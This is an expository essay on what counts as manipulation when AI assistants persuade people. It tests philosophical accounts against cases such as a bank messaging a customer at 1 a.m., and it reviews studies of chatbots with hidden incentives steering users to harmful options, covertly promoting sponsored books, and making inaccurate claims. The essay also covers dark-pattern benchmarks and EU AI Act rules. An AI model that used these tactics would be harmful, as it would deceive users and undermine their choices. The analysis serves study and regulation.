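A bank offers a savings plan that pays 4 percent a year for five years, so $10,000 grows to $12,167. Its ordinary account pays 2 percent, which would give $11,041. Anyone who leaves the plan early loses all the interest. The managers offer the plan only to customers it suits, and an AI assistant writes each message using the customer's file. The three messages below are all true and all mention the penalty.

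- **Amina** runs a market stall and gets lost when people talk about annual rates. The assistant gives her the two final sums in dollars.
- **Owen** wants to help pay for his granddaughter's training. The assistant points out that the plan ends in the summer she leaves school.
- **Lena** is ashamed of how little she has saved. Her file shows that she agrees to almost anything late at night if it promises relief, so the assistant writes to her at 1 a.m.: "You are 52 and you have $10,000."

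The managers approved the first two approaches because they help customers understand the plan, and the third because it sells.

| Account | Amina | Owen | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass account | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Manipulation only on the loose reading, since she still deliberates |
| Trickery and mistake accounts | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Manipulation if the managers expect excessive shame or a weak-willed choice |
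| Reason-tracking account | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation, because the plan suits her and they would not send the message otherwise |
| Carelessness account | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Manipulation |
| Hidden-influence account | Not manipulation | Depends on whether the bank hides how it knew about his granddaughter | Manipulation if the bank hides why it wrote at that hour |

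The reason-tracking account gives the least plausible verdict on Lena's case, as it did on the dentist's appointment card. The plan is good for her, but the bank chose the hour when she was least able to consider whether it was.

The assistant could also exploit Owen's love for his granddaughter, the same value it had earlier helped him act on, by bringing her up again and again until he put in money he needed for heating. One way to distinguish helping from exploiting is to ask whether the message helps someone see how an option serves their values, or works only because they will give something more weight than they think it deserves.

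### How much personalization adds

*Tailored to you* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Sandra Matz and colleagues matched AI-generated messages about products, politics and health to people's psychological profiles. In one experiment, ChatGPT wrote an advertisement for a weekend in Rome to suit each participant's strongest personality trait. People who saw the tailored version first were willing to pay about $117 more for the trip than people who first saw a generic version. A similar test with sneakers found no significant difference. Across the study, 20 of 33 tests showed a significant effect in the expected direction.

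Most of these tests asked people how persuasive they found an advertisement or how much they would pay. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats perceived persuasiveness and actual changes in attitude as separate outcomes. The distinction matters because an extravert may like an advertisement written for extraverts without wanting the phone any more than before.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports a much larger effect, citing a 2025 study by Salvi and colleagues for the claim that personalization raises the odds of persuasion by 81.2 percent. But that figure compares GPT-4, given personal information, with human debaters, so it combines the effect of personalization with whatever other advantages the model had.

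In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of personalization better by randomly varying whether the model used information about the participant. In three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, language models tried to persuade participants on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement before and after conversations of two to ten turns.

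The study tested three methods of personalizing messages. The simplest gave the model the participant's initial opinion and their written explanation of it. The second trained models on conversations that included this information along with age, party, ideology and other details. The third used a separate model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that particular person.

| Comparison | Additional persuasion, in percentage points |
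|---|---|
| Personalized instead of not personalized | 0.43 |
| A model trained with ten times the computing power | 1.59 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies that a second model predicts will persuade (open-source models) | 2.32 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message | 2.94 |

None of the three methods added more than one point. However, the comparison group also talked with a model, which could respond to what they told it even without a file. The 0.43 points therefore measure the benefit of knowing about someone in advance, not the whole benefit of adapting to her. The information was also more like Owen's file than Lena's. It covered people's opinions and circumstances, not when they make bad decisions, so the experiments provide little evidence about messages aimed at weak points.

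### Persuasion by the number of facts

The instruction to use facts and evidence was more persuasive than instructions to use storytelling, appeals to moral values or any other strategy Hackenburg and colleagues tried. It moved people by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Strategies that produced more checkable claims also tended to persuade more, by about 0.30 points for each additional claim. The number of claims accounted for an estimated 44 percent of the variation in persuasion among all conditions tested.

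*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that the AI became only as persuasive as the human experts when researchers limited its throughput. The number of claims also predicted which humans were more persuasive, so it seems to matter for people too.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, found something similar in elections. They randomly assigned people to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 United States, 2025 Canadian or 2025 Polish election. The conversations had larger effects than video advertisements usually do, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. According to a Nature Asia press release (2025), facts and evidence about policy persuaded voters more than arguments about the candidates' personalities.

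Some of the models' factual claims were inaccurate. In the elections, models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, an automated checker, which the researchers had compared with professional fact-checkers, rated 81 percent of the models' claims as accurate. But the most persuasive instruction, which was to use facts, made some models less accurate. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were accurate with this instruction, compared with 78 percent with other instructions.

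The errors themselves may not persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, and it did not become more persuasive. This is a weak test, since the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.51 percentage points. But across all conditions, inaccurate claims also didn't predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

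### Reasoning from bad information

These findings create a problem for the bypass account. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims in an average conversation. At 62 percent accuracy, a participant would have heard nine or ten inaccurate ones. If she weighed all the claims and changed her mind, she did so through her own reasoning, so on a strict reading of the bypass account she was not manipulated.

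A defender could reply that rational persuasion requires evidence the listener can assess, and that nobody can check 25 claims in a nine-minute conversation, the average length in the study. But people can't check most of what they read in an encyclopedia either, and they still reason when they decide to trust it. The defender would need to say when it is reasonable to take a speaker's word, which the idea of bypassing reason doesn't explain.

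The trickery account counts deliberate falsehoods as manipulation. It applies less clearly to unintended errors, because a campaign that tells a model to use facts may not want anyone to believe anything false. The carelessness account fits these errors better if the campaign knows that its instruction makes the model less accurate and uses it anyway because it wins votes.

### True facts presented unevenly

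A message can mislead even if every statement in it is true, so better fact-checking would not solve the whole problem. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) distinguishes cherry-picking, which leaves out readily available contrary evidence, from leaving out the background needed to understand an event.

*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested how models handle a fixed set of facts. Each of its 160 scenarios contained six statements, three for a decision and three against, which the model was to treat as true. Twelve model configurations each summarized the statements twice, first with neutral instructions and then with a role in an institution and a goal, such as increasing enrollment, but no instructions on how to pursue the goal.

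The models rarely left anything out. To measure omission, the researchers took the share of favorable facts each summary included and subtracted the share of unfavorable ones. If a goal led a model to drop one unfavorable fact, this score would rise by 0.33, but the average change ranged from −0.004 to 0.031. The goal had a clearer effect on wording, which the researchers scored from −1 to 1 according to whether it hindered or helped the institution's aim. This score rose by 0.15 to 0.30. One model, for example, described a cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900". Favorable facts also tended to come earlier. The experiment did not measure how readers respond.

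Suppose the bank's assistant did the same with Owen. It opens with the guaranteed rate and his granddaughter's last year at school, and ends by mentioning the penalty as "a small condition". Owen's roof is old and he may need the money next winter, but the managers honestly think the plan suits him anyway.

Noggle's version of the trickery account handles this case well because it includes a standard for attention. If the managers think Owen should consider the penalty carefully but word the message so that he won't, they are manipulating him. On the reason-tracking account they are not, because they would not sell the plan to someone it didn't suit. Applying that account's test to each argument separately leads to the same result, since every favorable fact gives Owen a real reason to join. The carelessness account may also not count this as manipulation, for the same reason.

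On the hidden-influence account, the managers manipulate Owen if they intend for him not to notice how they arranged the facts. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested whether such concealment matters in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. In July 2026, they had 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom talk with a chatbot running on gpt-5.6-terra. The chatbot argued for one of 60 policies, following an instruction from Hackenburg and colleagues to persuade with facts and evidence without revealing that it was trying to persuade.

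One group received no disclosure and moved 12.6 points toward the chatbot's position. A second group saw a label saying the content was AI-generated and moved 13.1 points, which is unsurprising because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. A third group saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the instruction to hide its goal, and moved 6.3 points.

The chatbot was the same in every group, so about half of its effect seems to have depended on people not knowing its instructions. This supports the hidden-influence account, but it doesn't show that the third group reasoned better. Some of them may have dismissed good evidence because they disliked being a target. The researchers also revealed the chatbot's aim, method and concealment together, so they can't tell which mattered most.

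### Withholding evidence in a good cause

The managers who downplay the penalty think they are helping Owen reach the right decision. Breakey calls one kind of well-meant selection "rational manipulation" and defines it by five conditions:

1. The speaker is trying to persuade someone of a conclusion.
2. The speaker believes the conclusion is true and rationally justified.
3. The speaker knows a true fact that the listener might take as important evidence against it.
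4. The speaker deliberately withholds the fact, for fear that it would mislead the listener.
5. The listener has no compelling reason to expect this.

Leading with one's best arguments does not meet the fourth condition. Breakey points out that nobody has unlimited time, and a speaker may reasonably spend it on what she considers most important. But burying a fact in the fine print to suppress it does meet the condition, and lack of time is a poor excuse in a long discussion. A chatbot with room for 25 claims in favor of a policy could presumably include one against it.

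Most of what Giannouris and colleagues observed would fall outside Breakey's definition, because the models changed the order and wording of facts but rarely omitted them. Calling the penalty "a small condition" is a borderline case. This is a limitation of the definition, since barely noticing a fact might mislead Owen as badly as never seeing it.

Breakey argues that rational manipulation wrongs people in three ways. It disregards their consent, because listeners would normally want to decide using everything they consider relevant. It disrespects them as thinkers by assuming they would handle the evidence badly. And it takes over a judgment that is theirs to make, even if the speaker would judge better. It also fails what Breakey calls a "sunlight test", because it works only if the listener doesn't know about it.

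Leaving out the penalty also creates practical risks. If Owen joins the plan and then learns about the penalty from a neighbor, he may abandon a sound decision because nobody prepared him for the objection. He may also stop trusting the bank when it is right.

One reply is that true beliefs matter, especially when lives depend on them. Breakey accepts that this might justify withholding evidence in rare and urgent cases, but not in ordinary life. He is also more lenient about teaching children, whose autonomy is still developing, and about leaving out facts the speaker knows the listener already has.

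The fifth condition is hard to apply to AI. Breakey mentions a car salesperson who is also the buyer's best friend, so the buyer may expect them to be frank. Similarly, customers may treat a bank's AI assistant partly as a salesperson and partly as a reference book. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr presented their chatbot to all participants as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, which gave everyone some reason to expect one-sided arguments. The instructions still made a large difference to those who saw them. A general awareness that someone has an interest in the outcome may not be enough to put people on their guard.

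### Microtargeting and mere means

Selective use of facts is harder to notice when different people receive different facts. In a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's collection, Fleur Jongepier and Jan Willem Wieland discuss political microtargeting, which uses personal data to send voters tailored messages. In an example they borrow, a politician's files suggest that Alice dislikes immigrants and that Bob is more progressive. Alice sees advertisements about plans to limit immigration, while Bob sees ones that leave out those plans and talk about fighting discrimination against immigrants in the job market.

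The politician may sincerely intend to do both, so neither advertisement has to be false. But Alice and Bob will each get the wrong idea of the politician's top priority. Jongepier and Wieland call this the "chameleon effect" and consider it a form of trickery.

They explain why it is wrong using Kant scholar Pauline Kleingeld's account of "mere means". On this account, someone uses a person merely as a means if she doesn't make her use of him conditional on his genuine consent, even if he does consent. In one of their cases, a company called Oxbridge Analytica profiles people's moral principles to help elect a fascist. A man named Frank sincerely approves, but the company would have gone ahead whatever he thought, so it uses him merely as a means too.

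Jongepier and Wieland think the relevant consent is voters' consent to give a party their vote. The party doesn't have to ask voters whether they agree to be manipulated, which would be an odd question. In Jongepier and Wieland's view, a party that cares about that consent in the right way wants people to make their own political choice, so it tells them honestly what its priorities are.

This argument has the advantage of applying whether or not microtargeting works. If personalization adds only 0.43 points, objections to its effects on elections are weaker, but a party that tries to trick Alice still treats her badly. However, the argument relies heavily on the trick. The trickery account already implies that the politician acts wrongly by giving Alice a false belief about his priorities, so the appeal to consent mainly adds an explanation of why this wrongs her.

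Jongepier and Wieland accept that microtargeting can respect people in principle, for instance when it encourages them to vote for whichever party they prefer. They doubt this will happen often and have some sympathy for a ban. By their standard, the bank's message to Amina seems acceptable, since it makes her consent better informed. The message to Lena does not, because the bank picked the hour when her agreement would be the weakest evidence of what she wanted.

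A campaign with a chatbot could go further than the politician and give every voter a different selection of true facts. To discover the problem, someone would have to compare what the chatbot told different voters, because checking each conversation for false claims would not reveal it.

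## Framing, defaults and other uses of cognitive bias

A campaign can mislead voters by choosing which true facts each of them sees. A surgeon can influence a patient's decision by how she words a single fact, such as by saying that 90 percent of patients survive an operation or that 10 percent die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose the operation when they hear the first version. This is a framing effect, and Gorin's doctor used it in reverse to discourage his ninety-year-old patient from having a treatment.

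Anyone can work out the death rate from the survival rate by subtracting it from 100. But "survive" makes a patient think of recovering and "die" makes him think of dying, and this seems to affect how he weighs the odds. His response may be partly reasonable, because he might guess that a surgeon who talks about survivors thinks well of the operation. If he is right, he has learned something useful from her wording, but if she only wants to fill her schedule, he has been misled by it.

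### Defaults, anchors and false scarcity

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing, such as a box that is already ticked. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, suggests that defaults work through a heuristic, a rule for deciding using only some of the available considerations. The rule is to do nothing if you don't know enough to make an informed decision. A new employee who doesn't understand pension funds therefore stays in the one her employer picked. She is responding to her own lack of information, and perhaps also to a guess that the employer picked something suitable.

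An anchor is a number that people start from when they estimate another number. Someone who asks $14,000 for a car worth $10,000 hopes that the buyer will bargain down from $14,000 instead of up from the buyer's own estimate. The buyer doesn't move far enough from the asking price, although it reflects only what the seller would like to get.

Scarcity works on the fear of missing a chance, and people may also take it as a sign that others want the same thing. If a hotel website truthfully says that only one room is left, a traveler has a good reason to hurry. If the hotel knowingly says this when forty rooms are empty, it gives her a false belief. The trickery account already counts that as manipulation, and the bias only helps to explain why the lie works.

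### Unavoidable framing and a crowded train

Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, who introduced the term "nudge", recommend using effects like these to help people. According to an article in The Philosophers' Magazine, they think of nudges as exploiting irrational biases for people's benefit. Critics reply that this is manipulation, however good the purpose.

Some defenders of nudges argue that framing is unavoidable. The surgeon has to give the figure in some form, and if she gives both forms, one has to come first. A cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level. Since some wording will influence the patient anyway, these defenders see nothing manipulative in choosing the wording that leads him to the better decision.

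The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with an analogy. Jones is on his way to a job interview on a subway train so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into each other. He sees a rival for the job and deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes. Jones isn't excused just because some bumping was inevitable.

The analogy shows that inevitability alone is not an excuse. It doesn't show that deliberate framing is wrong, because Jones also means to harm his rival. A passenger who has to lean one way or the other when the train brakes does nothing wrong by choosing to lean away from a small child.

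The surgeon could also toss a coin for each patient to decide which figure comes first, an alternative the defenders overlook. The order might still influence the patient, but nobody would have chosen it for that purpose. If she steers him instead, she has to defend the steering itself. The argument that influence is unavoidable does not help the hotel, which did not have to invent a shortage.

### Why nobody agrees on a list

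The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no consensus about which psychological mechanisms are manipulative, though a list would be convenient for regulators. One reason is that philosophers disagree about whether the mechanisms are irrational. Parmer discusses Neil Levy's view that nudges address "reasoning mechanisms" by making considerations salient and disposing people to give them their actual weight. But a tobacco advertisement can make it salient that some attractive people smoke, which is no reason to buy cigarettes. Levy says the mechanism is misfiring in such cases. Parmer is sympathetic but points out that this requires knowing what the mechanism is. Psychologists often describe these processes as fast, effortless and usually unconscious, which he thinks describes only their symptoms.

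A second reason is that a manipulator can use a sensible mechanism. Doing nothing when you don't know enough is often a good rule. An employer who knows that new staff follow it could make the default pension fund the one that pays the employer a commission. An employee who keeps the default is reasoning well, but she still ends up in the fund the employer wanted. Parmer thinks that nudges of this kind are manipulative because they exploit people's ability to guide themselves in order to undermine their autonomy in other ways. Putting defaults on the list would count an employer who honestly picked the best fund as a manipulator, while leaving them off would miss the one who took the commission.

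### Correcting one bias with another

Parmer describes a surgeon whose patient has a cancerous growth in his throat. The operation may not remove all of it, and he will need a feeding tube for a long time afterward. She suspects that he will give the tube and the pain of recovery too much weight and refuse. So she considers telling him that four out of five similar patients are free of cancer for at least five years, rather than that one in five still has it. Either way, she would inform him fully about the tube.

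On several accounts, she would not have wrongfully manipulated the patient. *Manipulation, salience, and nudges* (2018) defends a trickery view on which a nudge is manipulative if it makes a fact more salient than its real importance warrants, but not if it merely highlights something true and important, such as the chance of a cure. Hanna could agree, provided the patient ends up deliberating no worse than before. Gorin would probably call what she did manipulation but not wrong, as he did in the case of a doctor who used framing to help a depressed patient.

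The case is harder to settle under the test of sufficient reflection that Sunstein (2015) proposes in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*. The surgeon gives her patient plenty to reflect on, but she chooses her wording for an effect he probably won't notice.

It matters whether the surgeon corrects the patient's bias or only offsets it. Suppose the chance of a cure deserves a weight of 6 and the burdens a weight of 4, but the patient gives the burdens a 7 and would refuse. If hearing "four out of five" raises the cure to 8, he will agree, as he would with the right weights, but he now overrates both. If the surgeon expects this, a trickery account should count her as a manipulator, because she has added a second mistake to the first. Introducing him to someone who has lived with a feeding tube might instead lower the 7 to 4, which would correct his bias and also leave him better prepared for the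 tube.

Her plan also depends on a guess that one man has weighed the tube incorrectly. An AI assistant that used the same wording with every patient would also push those who had weighed it correctly.

### Agents with hidden incentives

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots can steer people toward bad options. They assigned 233 participants to either financial or emotional decisions. Each participant considered three hypothetical situations, such as buying a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work, and rated four options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns with a GPT-4o agent.

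One option was good and three were harmful. For purchases, the harmful options were a product that probably didn't exist, one that exceeded the buyer's needs and budget, and one with a low initial price and an expensive subscription. A neutral agent tried to help the participant. A second agent had a hidden incentive, earning 100 points for getting the participant to favor one harmful option, 50 for another and none for the good one. A third agent had the same incentive and a list of established manipulation strategies.

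| Change in preferred option | Neutral agent | Hidden incentive | Hidden incentive and strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial, to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional, to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional, to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives 35.8 and 62.3 percent for the first two figures, which doesn't change the pattern.

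The list of strategies made no significant difference to how often people switched to a harmful option, but it may have made the agent's ulterior motive easier to notice. In the financial scenarios, 28.9 percent of participants who talked to the agent with strategies mentioned signs of such a motive, compared with 13.2 percent of those who talked to the agent with only the incentive.

Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to influence people. That is a little too strong, because even the agent without the list of strategies knew each participant's personality traits and had instructions to consider the related vulnerabilities. The experiment also provides little evidence about scarcity, because the agent with the list used urgency in only 3 percent of its financial replies, far less often than it tried to make people feel good or divert their attention.

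Later studies suggest that the effect isn't limited to GPT-4o, though they measured changes in belief rather than choices between options. Shen and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with 115 people and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and beliefs changed by almost the same amount on average (15.8 and 15.7 points, ignoring direction). Smith and colleagues used a third model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, for the agent that shifted beliefs in their control group.

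The researchers in all these experiments gave the model an incentive, whereas *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) looked for manipulative behavior without supplying one. The team wrote 660 prompts designed to elicit "dark patterns", which are design tricks that steer users against their own intentions, and tested 14 language models. Three of those models also judged all the replies. On average, 48 percent of conversations contained the dark pattern the prompt was meant to elicit. The rate ranged from 30 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. The most common pattern was "sneaking", or changing the meaning of a text that the user wants summarized or rephrased, at 79 percent, and the least common was sycophancy, at 13 percent.

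These figures don't show how often users meet dark patterns, since the prompts were adversarial and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. None of the six categories covers framing, defaults, anchors or scarcity, and one of them, willingness to produce harmful content, need not involve manipulating the user. Akbulut and colleagues point out that such benchmarks also can't show whether anyone changes their mind.

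### Choosing a book with a chatbot's help

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied a choice closer to a real purchase. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book they expected to receive. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used a search engine, and others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

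| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

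Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time. Compared with that baseline, putting those books first, a typical nudge, had little effect, while persuasion had a large one. The chatbots praised nearly all the sponsored books, but the best predictors of someone choosing one were flat descriptions of the other books and caveats about them. The chatbots chose when to use these tactics, so the result is a correlation.

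On the reason-tracking account, this is clearly manipulation. The chatbot promoted randomly chosen books, so it would have pushed a book just as hard if another had suited the reader better.

### Three remedies for a hospital's assistant

Suppose a hospital offers an operation only to patients it would help, and an AI assistant explains the operation to them before they decide. The managers find that more patients agree when told that 90 percent survive than when told that 10 percent die, so they tell the assistant to give the survival rate.

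On the reason-tracking account, the managers are not manipulators, because they wouldn't use the wording on patients who had no good reason to agree. They are manipulators on the carelessness account, because they chose the wording for its effect and not for what it shows patients, and on the hidden-influence account if they mean to keep patients from noticing that choice. On the trickery account, they are manipulators if they think patients will end up worrying less about dying than they should. On the bypass account, they are manipulators only if the account is read loosely, because the patients still deliberate.

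The simplest remedy is to give both frames: "Out of 100 people, 90 survive and 10 die." This leaves the managers with little to hide and makes it obvious that both figures express the same fact. The order may still matter, but the assistant could randomize it.

Giving both frames won't counter a default, though the hospital could require patients to tick a box themselves. Giving both frames also won't stop an assistant from using its questions to steer people. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a simulated shopping assistant that can ask about the one feature on which a sponsored product excels. The customer answers truthfully but never gets to mention what she cares about more. An explicit instruction to steer through questions affected the simulated choices, but a mild commercial instruction had no effect.

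The second remedy is to disclose the frame, and the evidence for it is mixed. In Salvi and colleagues' book experiment, the warning and labels reduced the share of sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They suggest that the labels showed readers which books were sponsored but did not help them see the chatbot's arguments as persuasion. Smith and colleagues tested an interface that explained individual replies, and it removed most of the shift in beliefs.

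Another possible explanation is that readers understood the labels and did not care, since the sponsored books were no worse than the others on average. Participants in all five groups were about equally likely to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. But when the researchers revealed the purpose of the experiment, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 points even in the group that had seen the labels, so those readers had apparently not learned everything they wanted to know from the labels.

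For the hospital, disclosure would mean adding, "We mention survival because more people then agree to the operation." A patient could then work out the death rate, but the assistant could just as easily have stated it. Disclosure is more useful when rewording can't remove the influence.

The third remedy is to choose the frame that best fits the user's reasons, which works well when she has stated them. A five-year loan of $5,000 at 12 percent interest costs about $111 a month, or $6,673 in all. A borrower who tells the assistant that she has $120 left each month after paying her bills needs the monthly figure, while one who says she wants to pay as little interest as possible needs the total.

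It works less well for the operation, because the patient is still trying to decide how much a one-in-ten chance of dying should matter to him. Until he has decided, the assistant can't know which frame would lead him to weigh that chance properly.

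## How laws and AI developers define manipulation

Accounts of manipulation disagree about whether a hospital manipulates its patients when its AI assistant quotes only the survival rate. Philosophers can leave this disagreement unresolved, but regulators and AI developers need a rule they can apply. Most of the rules they have written combine several accounts, and some add conditions that no account includes.

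### The European Union's ban

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has banned some kinds of manipulation since February 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how the Commission reads the ban. Article 5(1)(a) applies to anyone who markets, supplies or uses an AI system if all of the following are true:

- The system uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques.
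- The techniques aim to distort someone's behavior materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
- She therefore makes a decision she would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm to her or to other people, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This ban also requires distorted behavior and significant harm, but it doesn't require that the person's ability to decide be impaired. A company that breaks either rule can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

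The techniques in Article 5(1)(a) fit different accounts of manipulation. An image that flashes by too quickly to notice is manipulative on both the bypass account and the hidden-influence account. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, which fits the trickery account. The Commission says manipulative techniques typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or situations that make people easier to influence, which resembles Rudinow's idea of playing on a supposed weakness.

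The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the ban as covering practices that manipulate people "without the individual noticing". On the Commission's broader reading, a technique can count even if the person knows someone is trying to influence her, as long as she can't control or resist the effect. Marianne understands how Twitter's algorithm provokes her and still comes away resentful. Her understanding alone would not exempt the algorithm from the ban.

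Nobody has to intend the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". The Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques from its training data, or because people give them good feedback. It exempts "merely incidental" manipulation if the company took appropriate precautions against any significant harm that was reasonably likely. This is close to Baron's view that recklessness can make someone a manipulator.

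The Commission also describes lawful persuasion, which the ban does not prohibit. Such persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but it involves explaining the AI system's objectives and how it works, and giving people relevant and accurate information. Few advertisements would meet this standard, but Article 5 prohibits only those that also meet its other conditions. Much commercial influence is therefore neither persuasion in the Commission's sense nor prohibited manipulation.

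### What the harm condition leaves out

The Commission imagines a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The chatbot falls outside the ban because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. Yet a message that smokers can't perceive is a very clear case of bypassing reason. The law here is closer to Barnhill's account, which requires that manipulation typically be against the target's interests, than to any account based only on the method.

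The bank that wrote to Lena at 1 a.m., when she was most ashamed of her savings, would probably escape the ban too, because the plan it sold her was suitable. Article 5(1)(b) wouldn't help her, because shame is not a vulnerability due to age, disability or economic situation. The Commission excludes even loneliness from that provision because anyone can feel it, though Article 5(1)(a) may cover exploiting loneliness. Lena would have a much stronger case if the bank had used the same message at the same hour to sell her a ruinous loan.

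The email about Biscuit the dog shows another gap. It won back about 4,200 more customers than the plain notice would have. If each of them spent $40 on food they didn't need, they would lose $168,000 in total, but nobody would suffer significant harm. The Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant, but it also says the effect on each individual should be significant.

The harm condition serves a reasonable purpose, since a ban on exploiting biases could otherwise cover much ordinary advertising. The Commission also argues for a narrow reading because these violations carry the Act's highest fines. Other laws, including European consumer law, cover some of the practices this leaves out. Consumer law has no such harm threshold for misleading practices, and a company can break it even with accurate information if the presentation distorts a consumer's decision. The dog food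 company might therefore face more legal risk under consumer law than under the AI Act.

### Changes and enforcement in 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July. It postponed some obligations for high-risk systems but, according to an independent guide, rolled back nothing already in force. The bans on manipulation and exploitation therefore still apply, as the European Commission's *AI Act* page confirms.

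The amendment also added bans, effective December 2, 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The bans apply to systems that "manipulate" images, but here the word means altering a picture, not influencing a person.

The new bans are still a useful comparison because they put a standard of care into the law itself. A provider that doesn't intend its system to produce such images still breaks the law if they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For manipulation, the detail about foreseeable harm and precautions is in the Commission's guidelines, which don't bind the courts.

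Enforcement has been slow to start. National authorities have much of the responsibility for it, but by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had given the Commission a point of contact, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The first test of the rules came in October, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The EU's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked other companies, and lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered such incidents, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. That investigation is unlikely to clarify what counts as manipulation.

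In September 2026, the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would address influence through emotional dependency, something Article 5 handles badly. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, points out that the AI Act's drafters didn't have relationships with chatbots in mind. The KIDS Act would require companies to avoid designing AI companions for minors that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". It would also cover many general chatbots.

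This proposal avoids having to define manipulation. A lonely fourteen-year-old could come to depend on a chatbot that is honest, open and kind in every message, and this would not clearly count as manipulation under any of the main accounts. But Roeingh asks how to distinguish engagement from dependency, and how a company could test for a harm that may take months to appear.

### Sunstein's right not to be manipulated

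Cass Sunstein's 2025 proposal for a legal right not to be manipulated also works without an exact definition. Sunstein sees manipulation as influence that doesn't respect people's capacity for reflective choice, but a law that banned all such influence would be vague and far too broad. He would begin with particular practices that are clearly manipulative and take money or time that people never really agreed to give up.

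Suppose a gym lets people join with one click but makes them go through nine screens to cancel, including one that asks whether they have given up on themselves. A legislature could require that cancelling take no more steps than joining. An inspector could enforce this rule by counting the screens, without deciding whether the gym bypassed anyone's reasoning, induced a faulty mental state or merely wore people down.

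The weakness of this approach is that the law can ban only practices that someone has already identified. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, chatbots promoted sponsored books partly by describing the other books without enthusiasm, which few legislators would have thought to ban. A chatbot that adapts its approach to each customer could also keep finding methods that aren't on the list. A general right would let courts deal with new methods as they appear, but they would then need a definition of manipulation, which the list was supposed to make unnecessary.

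### Impaired reasoning or incomplete awareness

Akbulut and colleagues, the Google DeepMind researchers who ran the nine experiments on harmful manipulation, needed a definition for testing models before release. They define manipulation as influencing someone's decisions by deliberately circumventing or degrading her capacity to reason. A manipulator can do this by exploiting heuristics and biases or by misrepresenting information. The definition combines the bypass and trickery accounts, and it borrows Noggle's phrase "faulty mental state". They treat deception as a special case of manipulation, a view Cohen would reject.

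Unlike the AI Act, this definition doesn't require a harmful outcome, since Akbulut and colleagues also count process harm. They also measure outcomes that fall short of significant harm, because researchers can't ethically inflict serious harm on volunteers, they want to detect many kinds of harm, and small harms to individuals may add up across a society. The last reason applies to the dog food customers.

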